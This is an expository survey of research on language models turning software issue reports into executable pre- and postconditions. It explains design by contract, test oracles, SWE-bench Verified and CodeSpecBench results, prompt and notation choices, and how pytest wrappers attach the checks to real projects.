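# Generating Executable Pre- and Postconditions from Issue Reports with Language Models

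## Contracts, test oracles and issue reports

An issue report is a description of a bug or a wanted change that a user or developer files on a software project's tracker. Executable preconditions and postconditions are short pieces of code that check a function while the program runs. A precondition checks the inputs and program state before the function starts, and a postcondition checks the output and resulting state after it finishes. Researchers have begun to ask whether a language model can turn the ordinary English of an issue report into checks that the faulty code fails and the repaired code passes. In the largest direct measurement, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 500 real issues with their benchmark, *CodeSpecBench*.

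### Preconditions, postconditions and contracts

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, starts from a request that sounds harmless: given a list of integers, remove duplicates. It has two readings. The function could keep one copy of each number, or it could drop every number that occurs more than once. Suppose the user meant the second. A Python function and its conditions might then look like this:

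```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]

def precondition(numbers):
    assert isinstance(numbers, list)
    assert all(isinstance(x, int) for x in numbers)

def postcondition(numbers, result):
    for x in result:
        assert numbers.count(x) == 1
    for x in numbers:
        assert x in result or numbers.count(x) > 1
```

Each `assert` line stops the program with an error if its condition is false. For the input `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` the function returns `[1, 3, 4]`, and both assertions in the postcondition hold. A function written according to the other reading would return `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and fail the first assertion, because 2 occurs twice in the input. A call that passes a string instead of a list fails the precondition before the function computes a result. The precondition and postcondition together form the function's specification.

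Bertrand Meyer introduced the idea of treating a precondition and postcondition as an agreement between two parties, and built it into the programming language Eiffel. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) compares a function call to hiring a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a parcel of at most five kilograms and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but has no obligation if the parcel is too heavy. The client corresponds to the calling code and the courier to the function, so a failed precondition means the bug is in the caller, while a failed postcondition means it is in the function.

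Contracts can also cover state that a function changes. Meyer's example is `put_child`, a routine that adds a node to a tree. Its precondition requires that the new node exist. Its postcondition requires that the current node be the new node's parent and have one more child than before the call. Checking the number of children requires recording the old count on entry, because the routine changes it.

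Meyer insists that a condition belongs either in the precondition or in an `if` inside the function, never in both. Everyday code doesn't follow this rule. In their conference talk on *Tratto*, a tool that writes conditions for Java code, Martín López, Zackrone and colleagues (2025) show a square-root function whose comment requires a non-negative argument but also specifies an exception for a negative one. They handle this by adding a third kind of condition, the exceptional postcondition, which covers the errors a function should raise. The choice matters for bug reports because, when a user reports that a call crashes, whoever writes the conditions has to decide whether the call or the function broke the contract.

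### The test-oracle problem

Every software test needs a test oracle, which Barr, Harman and colleagues define in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. They call the difficulty of obtaining one the oracle problem. Tools have long been able to generate thousands of test inputs, but judging the outputs is harder, and it usually falls to a person when no specification exists. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, give the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. To judge whether "no" is the correct answer for 1900, a tester must already know that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

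An ordinary test, such as `remove_duplicates([1, 2, 3, 2, 4]) == [1, 3, 4]`, specifies the expected output for only one input. A postcondition applies to every call, including calls nobody thought of in advance, which makes it valuable for checking results on large sets of automatically generated inputs. Molinelli, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Tratto*, call the first a concrete oracle and the second an axiomatic oracle.

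A postcondition can cover every input and still be weaker than a test on a given input. The single test would reject `[4, 3, 1]` and `[1, 1, 3, 4]`, but the postcondition above would accept both, because neither of its assertions constrains the order of the result or how often a number appears in it.

A specification can fail by rejecting valid behaviour or by accepting invalid behaviour. Chen and colleagues call acceptance of valid behaviour *correctness* and rejection of invalid behaviour *completeness*. The older literature uses such terms inconsistently. Barr and colleagues call an oracle "complete" if it accepts everything valid and "sound" if it accepts nothing invalid, while Lahiri uses the two terms the other way round.

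Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of oracles that involve language models and sorted them by what one would cite to defend a verdict, such as a written description of the intended behaviour, the existing code, or the model's own training. A condition written from an issue report should be based on the report. Where the reporter left something out, the model has to fill the gap from the code or from its training, and a reader can't tell this from the finished assertion, because the same text could have come from any of these sources.

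### SWE-bench Verified

To test generated conditions, researchers need real issues where the correct behaviour is known. Chen and colleagues used issues from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects, including the plotting library Matplotlib and the algebra system SymPy.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the parent dataset, *SWE-bench*, from about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests before and after applying the rest of each change, and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 issues.

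Each surviving issue comes with a buggy version of the project from just before the developers' repair, a fixed version from just after it, and two sets of tests. Trigger tests, which the dataset labels FAIL_TO_PASS, fail on the buggy version and pass on the fixed one. Regression tests, labelled PASS_TO_PASS, pass on both and check behaviour that the repair should not change. Chen and colleagues used a test set enlarged with model-written tests. It has on average only 3.1 trigger tests per issue, compared with 120.3 regression tests.

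"Verified" refers to a human screening described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). OpenAI had 93 professional developers review 1,699 of the original issues. Three developers rated each issue, and the most severe rating counted. They flagged 38.3% of the issues as underspecified and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid repair. The screening removed a report on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, in which the reporter had noticed that a `copy` parameter had no effect and asked whether they were missing something. The accompanying test required a deprecation warning in exact words that scikit-learn's developers chose later, while discussing the repair, so nobody could have derived the wording from the issue for either a patch or a postcondition.

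The 500 remaining issues are therefore clearer than those in a project's tracker usually are, so results on them probably overstate the models' ability somewhat. OpenAI also warns that models trained on public code have likely encountered these projects, so a model may already have seen the repaired function. The developers who screened the issues judged whether each was clear enough to repair, which is a lower bar than whether it determines how a function should behave on every call.

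### What an issue report contains

Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, went through the same 500 issues and marked what kind of information each passage carries. They classed 441 as bug reports, 41 as feature requests and 18 as requests to restructure code. In the bug reports they found the following:

| Information | Share of 441 bug reports |
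|---|---|
| Summary of the problem | 100% |
| Observed behaviour | 98% |
| Steps to reproduce | 85% |
| Expected behaviour | 66% |
| Suggested fix, in words | 19% |
| Affected function | 18% |
| Affected line | 14% |
| Suggested fix, as code | 9% |
| Affected file | 5% |

Reporters nearly always describe the symptom, but a third of them leave out the expected behaviour, which is the information a postcondition is written from. Developers do not seem to miss it much. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025), a study of issue trackers, ranks six elements of a bug report by how much they help developers, with steps to reproduce first and expected behaviour last. That order makes sense for someone who has to find a fault and already knows what the program is meant to do.

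Fewer than one report in five identifies the function at fault. This figure is rough because the two annotators who labelled each issue disagreed about this category in 19% of cases. Some reports include a stack trace, the list of function calls in progress when a program crashed, but it may not include the faulty function. *SBEST* (2024) cites a 2010 study that found a faulty method in just over 47% of the stack traces taken from bug reports. In the original SWE-bench, the developers' repairs change three functions on average, in projects of about 438,000 lines, while the average issue is 195 words long. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that an issue may underspecify the root cause and that the relevant code is often scattered across many files.

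OpenAI presents a short report from SymPy as an example of a good one. The reporter calls a function named `kernS` on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` and gets an error because the function uses a variable before giving it a value. The report contains only a title and a few lines of code. The developers' trigger test checks that the same call now returns the expression 2x/(x−1). The report gives a programmer enough to make the repair, but it provides little information for writing a postcondition. The reporter never states what `kernS` should return for this text or any other, or whether malformed text is a legal input. A function that always returned zero would satisfy a postcondition that only ruled out the reported error.

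A function's comment is an easier source of pre- and postconditions than an issue report in almost every respect. It is attached to the function it describes, so the relevant function does not have to be located. Its author is usually trying to describe all calls to the function rather than a single failure. In Java, documentation comments use the Javadoc format, which has separate tags for each parameter, the return value and the exceptions. These tags correspond closely to preconditions, postconditions and exceptional postconditions.

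How much the gaps in issue reports matter depends on the task. Bruno and colleagues took 65 unusually full reports, deleted selected passages, and had a repair agent attempt each version with three different models. Deleting both the expected behaviour and the steps to reproduce made no significant difference to the agent's success. Deleting the suggested fixes and the clues to the bug's location reduced the odds of success to 0.42 times their original value. It would be risky to assume that the first result also applies to generating conditions, because a postcondition has to state the expected behaviour. A repair agent can examine the code, try a change and see whether the symptom goes away without ever stating it.

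### Earlier routes to the same conditions

Before language models, attempts to produce conditions automatically drew mostly on comments or on the running program.

The comment-based tools include @tComment (2012), Toradocu (2016) and Jdoctor (2018), which apply fixed rules to Javadoc. A tool matches a phrase such as "must not be null" against a stored pattern, links the words to the function's parameters, and writes the corresponding Java condition. C2S (2020) took a related approach, aligning words in comments with terms in a specification language. Fixed rules can miss a condition when a programmer words it differently. Molinelli and colleagues give the example of a parameter in the charting library JFreeChart with the comment "the series index (zero based)". Any programmer would infer that the index cannot be negative, but Jdoctor has no pattern for the phrase and produces nothing.

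In a comparison by the developers of a competing tool, Jdoctor recovered 16% of the conditions it should have found, against 89% for GPT-4. When the developers reworded 55 comments into 220 variants, Jdoctor produced a correct condition for 49 of them and GPT-4 for 208. Their figures may be biased, but the gap is very large. However, only 24% of the conditions GPT-4 wrote were correct, against 62% of Jdoctor's, and 552 of GPT-4's 1,213 conditions did not compile. Better patterns would not have brought the rule-based tools much closer to handling issue reports, which have no tags and often do not mention the function in question.

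Daikon, a tool from 1999, uses no text, so it works even on code without comments. It runs the program many times, records the values of variables as functions start and finish, and reports properties that held on every run. These properties come from a fixed set of forms, such as "x is never zero" or "the output is sorted". But they reflect only what the code currently does. Mughal and Bilal point out that an oracle derived from an implementation can catch later changes but not a bug that is already there. This objection applies to Daikon when it runs on the buggy version of a project. If the fault shows up in the recorded runs, Daikon either reports the faulty behaviour as a property or omits the property that the fault violates.

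Text written by people can supply information that program runs lack. Lahiri describes an experiment on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects, in which language models wrote postconditions from natural-language descriptions. The postconditions caught one in eight of the bugs, including some that Daikon had missed.

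## What the model is shown and what it is asked to write

A model writes a condition from its prompt and what it learned in training. Most experiments have used prompts with more information than a bug report alone, and the scores depend heavily on what researchers included.

### The CodeSpecBench repository prompt

For each of the 500 issues, Chen and colleagues give the model the text of the issue, the source files that the developers' repair changed, and the names of the functions to be modified. SWE-bench calls this its Oracle setting, meaning that the files are chosen using the known repair; the term is unrelated to test oracles. The prompts average 19,700 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), compared with about 500 for the self-contained programming puzzles in the other half of the benchmark. About 85% of the issue prompts fit into 32,000 tokens, but roughly 1% exceed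 128,000, which is more than most of the tested models can accept.

The model has to reply with one complete Python file containing a precondition, a postcondition and the code that wraps them around the target function. To show the format, Chen and colleagues include a toy function called `add`, with a precondition that both arguments be numbers and a postcondition that the result equal their sum. They tell the model to check whether the target function, once modified, does what the issue requires. The model is shown only the faulty version, so it has to describe the behaviour of code it hasn't seen. Each score is based on one answer per issue.

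The toy example makes the task look easier than it is. Its postcondition recomputes the answer, which works for addition. But for a function deep inside Django, a framework for building websites, recomputing the answer could amount to writing the repair.

### How much the prompt gives away

When a report arrives on a real issue tracker, nobody knows yet which function the fix will change. Few reporters name the function or its file, so for most issues the prompt includes information that the reporter did not provide.

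*SpecRover* (Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury, 2024) gives some idea of how much this help matters. Its repair agent starts with only the issue and the buggy codebase and has to search for the relevant code itself. The agent failed to resolve 207 issues in a 300-issue subset of SWE-bench. Ruan and colleagues attribute 107 of these failures to ambiguous issue descriptions. Of the other 100, the agent changed the wrong place in 61 and found the right place but wrote the wrong change in 39. The agent ran mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and current models presumably choose the wrong place less often. Still, the CodeSpecBench prompt removes this cause of failure almost entirely, so models probably score higher on it than they would with only the issue and the codebase.

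A wrong location would harm generated conditions at least as much as it harms patches. Conditions attached to a function that does not contain the bug would probably pass on both the buggy and fixed versions, so they would not help detect the bug.

Some models may be able to identify the location of the repair anyway. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini only the project's name and the issue text, and asked which files and functions a repair would change. For 34 issues, it gave an exact file path and a changed function or class, although the issue text contained none of these names. The repairs may have been in its training data, or it may have guessed correctly from the project's conventions. Four of the five models compared did about as well on these 34 issues as on the rest. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better on them, passing 6 of the 34 (18%) but only 6% of the others. With so few issues, this is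 weak evidence either way.

### One case from issue to conditions

One SymPy issue shows how a report becomes a pair of conditions. The reporter calls SymPy's `as_set` method to get the set of solutions to n·cos(n) − 3·sin(n) = 0 and gets a `NotImplementedError`. They suggest the answer should "probably" be a `ConditionSet`, which describes solutions by the condition they satisfy instead of listing them, and write out the one they expect. According to SymPy's documentation, the solver `solveset` returns a `ConditionSet` when it cannot solve every part of an equation. Here it would be the set of all real numbers n for which the equation holds.

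This report is unusually good for writing a postcondition because it includes the expected output. It is less helpful for locating the bug, because its title names `solveset`, while the prompt marks a different function for modification. That function is `_eval_as_set`, an internal method in another part of SymPy that the reporter never mentions. A model given only the report might well have written its conditions for `solveset`.

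Shortened and with simpler variable names, the conditions that Chen and colleagues print for this issue look like this:

```python
def precondition(self):
    assert isinstance(self, Relational)
    assert len(self.free_symbols) == 1

def postcondition(self, result, error):
    n = Symbol("n", real=True)
    reported = Eq(n*cos(n) - 3*sin(n), 0)
    if self == reported:
        assert error is None
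        assert isinstance(result, ConditionSet)
        assert result.sym == n
        assert result.condition == reported
        assert result.base_set == S.Reals
    elif error is None:
        assert isinstance(result, Set)
```

Here `self` is the equation or inequality to solve, and the precondition requires it to have exactly one unknown. The model could have written this precondition without the report, since `_eval_as_set` already contains an equivalent assertion.

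For the reported equation, the postcondition forbids the error and specifies every part of the answer. For any other equation, it requires only that the result be some kind of set, and it requires nothing if the function raises an error. A "repair" that checked for this one equation and returned the expected answer would pass, as would a function that still crashed on the same equation written with x in place of n.

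The model could have written a broader rule, for instance that `_eval_as_set` must never raise `NotImplementedError` for an equation in one unknown. That would catch both of these cheats. But the reporter does not say that every such equation should work, and if the repaired SymPy still raises the error for some of them, the rule would reject correct code. The issue does not establish how far to generalise from its one example.

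### Asking for the whole behaviour or for one aspect

The wording of the request also affects how much behaviour the model tries to capture in a condition. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), using 164 short Python problems, each with a written description, a reference solution and an average of 775 tests. The `remove_duplicates` function comes from this collection. Half of their prompts let the model describe the function's whole behaviour, which it usually tried to do, and half told it to capture only one aspect. They tried both kinds with and without the reference solution. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model StarChat each wrote ten postconditions per problem for each of the four prompts, 19,680 in all.

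Endres and colleagues counted a postcondition as correct if the reference solution satisfied it on every test. To measure its strength they used mutants, which are faulty variants of a function. GPT-3.5 attempted each problem 200 times and then wrote 200 more versions with an instruction to include an error. They kept the versions that failed the tests in distinct ways, a median of 55 per problem, and recorded what share of them each correct postcondition rejected. For GPT-4 the results were:

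| Request to GPT-4 | Correct postconditions | Average share of mutants caught |
|---|---|---|
| Whole behaviour, description only | 63% | 0.85 |
| Whole behaviour, with reference code | 71% | 0.82 |
| One aspect, description only | 77% | 0.52 |
| One aspect, with reference code | 76% | 0.56 |

When the prompt contained only the description, asking for one aspect of the behaviour made GPT-4's conditions correct more often but much less able to catch faults. In one problem, a function must replace spaces with underscores and any run of more than two spaces with a dash. When asked for the whole behaviour, GPT-4 wrote a long condition that was wrong. When asked for one aspect, it required only that the result contain no spaces. This condition is correct, but a function that deleted the spaces would also satisfy it.

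Many of the single-aspect postconditions were weaker still. Endres and colleagues hand-labelled 900 that GPT-4 had written. Nearly half checked the result's type, and type checks caught only 27% of the mutants on average. Checks that required part of the result to equal a computed value caught 89%, but only about one postcondition in six included such a check.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date. The trade-off may well still hold, since a condition that specifies more has more chances to be wrong. In ten attempts per problem to specify the whole behaviour, GPT-4 produced at least one correct postcondition for 144 of the 164 problems, so asking for the whole behaviour is the better choice when the wrong conditions can be reliably discarded. Otherwise, weaker conditions might be preferable because they raise fewer false alarms.

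### Showing the code

Endres and colleagues found that reference code made no significant difference to correctness (p = 0.42). But their test compared only six pairs of averages, so it could have missed a real effect. GPT-4 gained eight points from the code when it tried to describe the whole behaviour.

Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, found a clearer benefit from adding code on harder material, 420 Python and Java functions from 121 real projects. They gave models a function's comment, its code, or both, and asked for a set of postconditions. From the comment alone, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote a correct set 59% of the time, and a correct set that also rejected every mutant 15% of the time. With the code added, these figures rose to 65% and 24%. GPT-5 rose from 43% to 52% on correctness and from 18% to 30% on the stricter measure. Models did almost as well with the code alone as with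 both, which suggests that they take most of a function's behaviour from the code.

Showing the model code is awkward for work on bug reports. Zhang and Zhai showed the models working code and then judged the conditions by that same code, but the code in CodeSpecBench is faulty in the behaviour the postcondition must describe. The model can still get information about parameters, types and neighbouring functions from it. On Defects4J, Endres and colleagues found that including even buggy code raised GPT-4's share of correct postconditions from 32% to 39%. But a model that infers behaviour mostly from code, like Daikon, risks copying the fault into its condition.

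### Assertions, functions and contract languages

Endres and colleagues asked models to write each postcondition as a single `assert` statement. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, suspect that this restriction holds models back, because programmers often can't fit a full postcondition into one assertion. They wrote 40 new tasks with reference postconditions, and 17 of these needed an explicit loop or recursion. One precondition requires a string of properly nested brackets, which the reference solution checks with a recursive function.

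Prasetya and colleagues' own prompt has two steps. The model first states the postcondition in English, then codes it as a Python function that returns true or false. They include the English step because a phrase such as "returns an increasingly sorted copy" describes the program and leaves the postcondition implicit. The model has to work out that the result must be in order and contain the same elements as the input. They did not run the same tasks with a single assertion or without the English step, so it is unknown how much the function or the English step helps.

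Chen and colleagues also chose Python functions. They argue that functions are flexible and can run directly against a project's tests, and that models are proficient in Python. Their functions contain `assert` lines, as in the SymPy example, and can include loops, helper functions and imports.

The alternative is a notation designed for contracts. Zhang and Zhai used icontract, a Python library in which programmers write conditions as short annotations above a function, and the Java Modeling Language (JML), in which they write them in specially marked comments. Both have a built-in way to refer to values from before the call. JML also has a symbol for "if this, then that", which a Python programmer has to write as "not this, or that".

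Contract languages are most useful to people who want a proof. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) describes turning comments and other text into contracts for software verifiers, tools that try to establish a property for every possible input without running the program. A verifier needs the precondition as well as the postcondition, since a function may be right only for the inputs it was meant to receive. Chen and colleagues note that OpenJML, a verifier for JML, can give unstable results when the code has complicated control flow or lacks extra annotations. Plain Python is enough for a check that only has to run alongside a project's tests.

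### Saving the state before the call

Some conditions compare the program after a call with the program before it, as the postcondition of Meyer's `put_child` does with the number of children. The notations differ in how they record the old value:

| Notation | Requiring one more child than before |
|---|---|
| Single assertion after the call | Impossible unless other code has saved the old count |
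| Python functions | Save `node.count` before the call, then `assert node.count == saved + 1` |
| icontract | `@snapshot(lambda node: node.count, name="before")` and `@ensure(lambda node, OLD: node.count == OLD.before + 1)` |
| JML | `ensures count == \old(count) + 1;` |

With icontract or JML, the library or tool saves the old values, but in plain Python the model has to write code to save them. That code must copy any value that can change. If it only keeps a reference to a list and the function then alters that list, the "old" value changes too.

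Models managed this in two Django issues. One, issue 12273, concerns a database record whose class inherits from another class. Each class has its own table, and a field links the child's record to its parent's. Setting the record's primary key, its unique identifier, to `None` should also reset the linked fields. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote a precondition that records the values of the linked fields before `_set_pk_val` runs, so that the postcondition can check that they were reset.

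Django automatically gives a class a display method for certain fields. In issue 11999, it had started to replace display methods that programmers had written themselves. The precondition looks for a custom method before Django processes the field and, if it finds one, stores it on the field object so that the postcondition can use it for comparison afterwards.

Both save state for the postcondition to use and demand little or nothing of the caller, so neither is a precondition in Meyer's sense. But Chen and colleagues found that preconditions in real projects were most informative when they saved state in this way, and less so when they only checked argument types.

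*SpecProbe* (2025) prompts the model to answer in four fields: the imports the check needs, the values to save before the call, the values to capture after it, and the condition itself. The model then doesn't have to invent a place to store the old values, and a program can assemble the parts. *SpecProbe* argues for this format on the grounds that a condition alone cannot express a change of state.

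### Errors in the notation

Models can also make mistakes in the use of a dedicated contract language. Zhang and Zhai took 50 incorrect sets of postconditions written by GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, picked one failing condition from each, and labelled the cause by hand. In 54% of cases, the model had misused the contract language or its library. In another 34%, the condition required behaviour that neither the comment nor the code supported. The remaining 12% were slips such as unmatched brackets.

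More than half of the Java mistakes in the largest group involved `\old`. JML evaluates the expression inside `\old(...)` as it was when the function started, so everything in it must already have existed then. In one example, the model put the variable `entry` there, but `entry` is created only while the postcondition is running, after the call. Zhang and Zhai take this as a sign that the models fail to distinguish the state before the call from the state after it, which is more serious than a typing error.

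Adding a short grammar guide to the prompt fixed much of the problem. Zhang and Zhai summarised the guide from the official documentation of icontract and JML and included brief examples. They report that the share of correct sets rose from 0.629 to 0.814 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 0.520 to 0.767 for GPT-5. However, Claude's 0.629 is an average over all three kinds of input, while the guided run used code and comment together. With that input, Claude scored 0.650 without the guide, so its real gain is about 16 percentage points.

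The guide helped less with strength. With it, only 28% of Claude's sets and 40% of GPT-5's were correct and rejected every mutant. Knowing the grammar lets a model express the conditions it has chosen, but it still has to work out which conditions to write.

Some behaviour is hard to check in any of these notations. Zhang and Zhai sampled 297 Python functions for their benchmark and dropped 87 because even their experts found it impractical to write a complete postcondition. They dropped 18 of these because of iterators, which supply their items one at a time and only once. A postcondition that reads the items to check them uses them up, so the caller receives an empty iterator. Other dropped functions print to the screen or write to a log, which leaves nothing for a condition to inspect afterwards. Bug reports concern such functions too, and a model may be unable to write a useful condition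 for them.

### Leaving the intent in prose

A model can also work out what a function should do without turning it into code. As Ruan and colleagues' agent searches a project, it writes a short summary of the intended behaviour of each function or class it retrieves, in light of the issue. Another part of the agent then receives the suspect locations with their summaries and writes the patch.

In one scikit-learn issue, the reporter complains that `mutual_info_score` crashes on an array of letters that an earlier version accepted. The crash happens because `check_array`, an input validation function that the reporter does not mention, tries to convert the letters to numbers. From the report and the code, the agent concluded that `check_array` should validate such an array without attempting the conversion. It turned a complaint about the function the user called into a requirement on the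 function at fault. A model answering the CodeSpecBench prompt often has to take the same step without writing it down.

Ruan and colleagues compared 101 of these summaries with the titles of the pull requests in which developers fixed the same issues, and found similar intent in 72. This test is lenient because a title is usually one sentence, and they included only issues where the agent had patched the same functions as the developers. The summaries also tended to describe how to change the code. That is useful for writing a patch but doesn't belong in a postcondition, which should accept a different repair that is equally good.

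Prose also lets a writer avoid decisions that code requires. According to the summary for `check_array`, the function should skip the conversion and "proceed with the validation". A programmer can work from that, but someone writing the `assert` lines would have to decide what type of array the function should return and how it should handle an array that mixes letters and numbers.

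## Attaching the conditions to a real project

A postcondition checks nothing until some code calls it with the function's real inputs and outputs. In an existing project, that code has to find the target function and intercept calls to it without affecting the rest of the project. In CodeSpecBench, the model writes this connecting code as well as the conditions. Chen and colleagues classified the failures of two models from 2025 and found that, for both models, the connecting code caused more failures than the conditions did.

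### How the checks run

Most of the projects in SWE-bench Verified run their tests with pytest, a Python testing tool. When pytest starts, it loads any file named `conftest.py` from the test directories and the directories above them. Developers normally use these files for settings and shared test data. A `conftest.py` file can also define a function named `pytest_sessionstart`, which pytest calls once, before looking for tests. According to pytest's documentation, this function works only in the `conftest.py` files that pytest loads at startup. Chen and colleagues place the model's file at the root of the project, or append it to the `conftest.py` already there.

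For the toy `add` function in the prompt, a complete answer could look like this:

```python
import chat.utils as utils

def pytest_sessionstart(session):
    original = utils.add

    def wrapper(a, b):
        precondition(a, b)
        total = original(a, b)
        postcondition(a, b, total)
        return total

    utils.add = wrapper

def precondition(a, b):
    assert isinstance(a, (int, float))
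    assert isinstance(b, (int, float))

def postcondition(a, b, total):
    assert total == a + b
```

At the start of the session, this code saves the original `add` under another name and puts the wrapper in its place. The project's files don't change, and the replacement lasts only while the tests run. When a test calls `utils.add(2, 3)`, the wrapper runs the precondition on 2 and 3, calls the original function, gets 5, runs the postcondition on 2, 3 and 5, and returns 5 to the test. If a faulty `add` returned 6, the postcondition would raise an error and the test would normally fail, even if the test didn't check the sum.

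The existing tests supply realistic calls, and their results show whether the conditions held. The same file can run against the buggy and the fixed version because it sits outside the code that the repair changes. But a mistake in the wrapper also makes tests fail, so someone has to read the error message to find out whether the function violated a condition or the checking code broke.

The toy wrapper has a gap that matters for bug reports. If the original function raises an error, Python leaves the wrapper immediately and the postcondition never runs. In the SymPy `as_set` issue, the error was the bug, so the generated wrapper had to catch it. In simplified form, it looks like this:

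```python
def wrapper(self):
    precondition(self)
    try:
        answer = original(self)
    except NotImplementedError as error:
        postcondition(self, None, error)
        raise
    postcondition(self, answer, None)
    return answer
```

`raise` passes the error on, so the test receives the same error as it would without the wrapper. But the wrapper catches only `NotImplementedError`, so a bad repair that made the function crash with a different error would bypass the postcondition.

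### Changes for Django and SymPy

Django and SymPy, which together supply 306 of the 500 issues, do not normally run their tests with pytest. SymPy has its own script, `bin/test`, but its tests also work under pytest. Chen and colleagues changed the test command and adapted the code that reads the results.

Django needed a larger change. Its test runner, `tests/runtests.py`, calls `setup_run_tests` before the tests begin. Chen and colleagues delete the line `import pytest` from the generated file and append the rest to that function, so that the wrapper is in place when the first test starts. The prompt needs no special instructions for Django, since it asks for a pytest file for every issue. However, the generated file would break if its remaining code used pytest.

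### Failures before any condition is judged

The following table gives the share of each model's classified failures that came from the connecting code:

| Cause of failure | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing import or undefined name | 33.4% | 26.4% |
| Wrapper never ran | 12.4% | 11.4% |
| Mismatched signature | 8.7% | 5.9% |
| Test environment failed | 8.0% | 6.2% |
| Syntax error | 2.7% | 26.4% |
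| Total | 65.2% | 76.3% |

The remaining failures came from what the conditions required.

**Syntax errors** stop Python from loading any of the conditions or the wrapper, because they all share one file. A single unclosed bracket in the postcondition is enough. DeepSeek's share of these errors is surprisingly high for a model that can write working patches. Some of them may come from answers that were cut off before the end, rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge of Python.

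**Missing imports and undefined names** are the largest group for Claude. In one example, a file used `ValidationError` without importing or defining it. The model often has to rely on memory to know where the project keeps anything outside the files in its prompt. It also has to match the specific version of the project being used, which may be several years old.

**Signature mismatches** occur when the project calls a wrapper with arguments it does not accept. For example, `wrapped_modify_field_list` failed because the project passed it an argument named `suppress_rtype`. The repair can also cause a mismatch by adding a parameter, since the model is given only the buggy version. A wrapper can avoid most of these errors by using `*args, **kwargs` to accept any arguments and pass them on. The example in the prompt instead lists the two parameters of `add` individually, and models that copy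 this style will produce more fragile wrappers.

**Environment failures** include runs in which the test suite crashed during setup and produced no output. The model may not have caused all of these.

**Wrappers that never run** are harder to notice, because they cause no error. One common cause is the way Python imports functions. Suppose another file in the project, `chat/bot.py`, contains this line:

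```python
from chat.utils import add
```

The line gives `bot.py` its own name for the original function. If Python loads `bot.py` before the wrapper replaces `utils.add`, every call from `bot.py` still goes to the original function and skips the checks. The documentation of *unittest.mock*, Python's library for replacing parts of a program during tests, and Batchelder's *Why your mock doesn’t work* both recommend replacing a function where other code looks it up, rather than where it is defined.

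The timing of `pytest_sessionstart` removes part of this problem. Pytest normally loads the test files after the hook has run, so a test file that imports `add` by name will usually get the wrapper. But the generated file has to import the project before it can install the wrapper, and this import can load many other project files that keep their own references to the original function. A model given only the repaired files can't identify which files do this.

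Wrapping a method on a class, as in the `as_set` example, is safer because Python normally looks up the method at every call. But a subclass that overrides the method bypasses the wrapper.

Outside a benchmark, a wrapper that never runs could easily mislead a developer. The fixed version passes all its tests, so the conditions seem right even though they never ran. A call counter in the wrapper would expose the problem.

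Some repairs add a new function, which leaves nothing to wrap in the buggy version. In Django issue 14089, the reporter wanted Python's built-in `reversed()` to work on `OrderedSet`, a set class that preserves the order in which items were added. The repair adds a `__reversed__` method. The smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, wrote a file whose precondition required `reversed()` to fail and whose `pytest_sessionstart` then added the missing method to the class. This precondition fails at startup on the fixed version, where `reversed()` works, and on the buggy version the file repairs the code it is supposed to check. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct patch for the same issue in a separate run, so its mistake here seems to have been about the purpose of the file rather than the bug.

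### SymPy issue 16597

SymPy lets users declare facts about a symbol, such as that it is an integer or an odd number. The fix for issue 16597 made such declarations imply that the symbol is finite. SymPy's *Release Notes for 1.5* describe the new rule in one sentence, and a postcondition for it can be simple.

The generated specification failed because of an import. It needed a module, which is a single file of Python code, but the import statement returned a function with the same name. Python's official tutorial explains how this can happen, using an imaginary package of sound tools. The package has a folder `effects` containing a file `reverse.py`. The folder also has a file named `__init__.py`, which Python runs when it loads the package. Suppose that `__init__.py` defines a function that is also named `reverse`, and that a programmer wants to wrap another function, `play_backwards`,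 which is inside `reverse.py`:

```python
from sound.effects import reverse
original = reverse.play_backwards
```

The first line imports the function `reverse` rather than the file of the same name, because Python looks for a file only if the package does not already define something with that name. The second line then fails because the function has no attribute named `play_backwards`. In a generated `conftest.py`, such an error would occur inside `pytest_sessionstart`, before any test had called the target function.

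Calling `importlib.import_module("sound.effects.reverse")` fixes this, because it imports the file by its full name and returns the module. A programmer who saw the error message would probably find this fix quickly, but the models in CodeSpecBench had one attempt and never saw an error message. They also might not have been able to spot the clash in advance, since the prompt includes a package's `__init__.py` only if the repair changed it.

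### How often the wrappers ran

Chen and colleagues also measured how often each model's wrapper could be installed and called at all, whatever its conditions required:

| Model | Wrapper installed and run |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 77.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 25.8% |
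| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 9.8% |

The weakest models failed because they could not write wrappers that ran. Qwen3-0.6B produced none, so its conditions could not pass on any issue. Among the stronger models, how often the wrappers ran was only loosely related to how many issues the model passed. GPT-5's wrappers ran more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, yet GPT-5 passed fewer than half as many issues.

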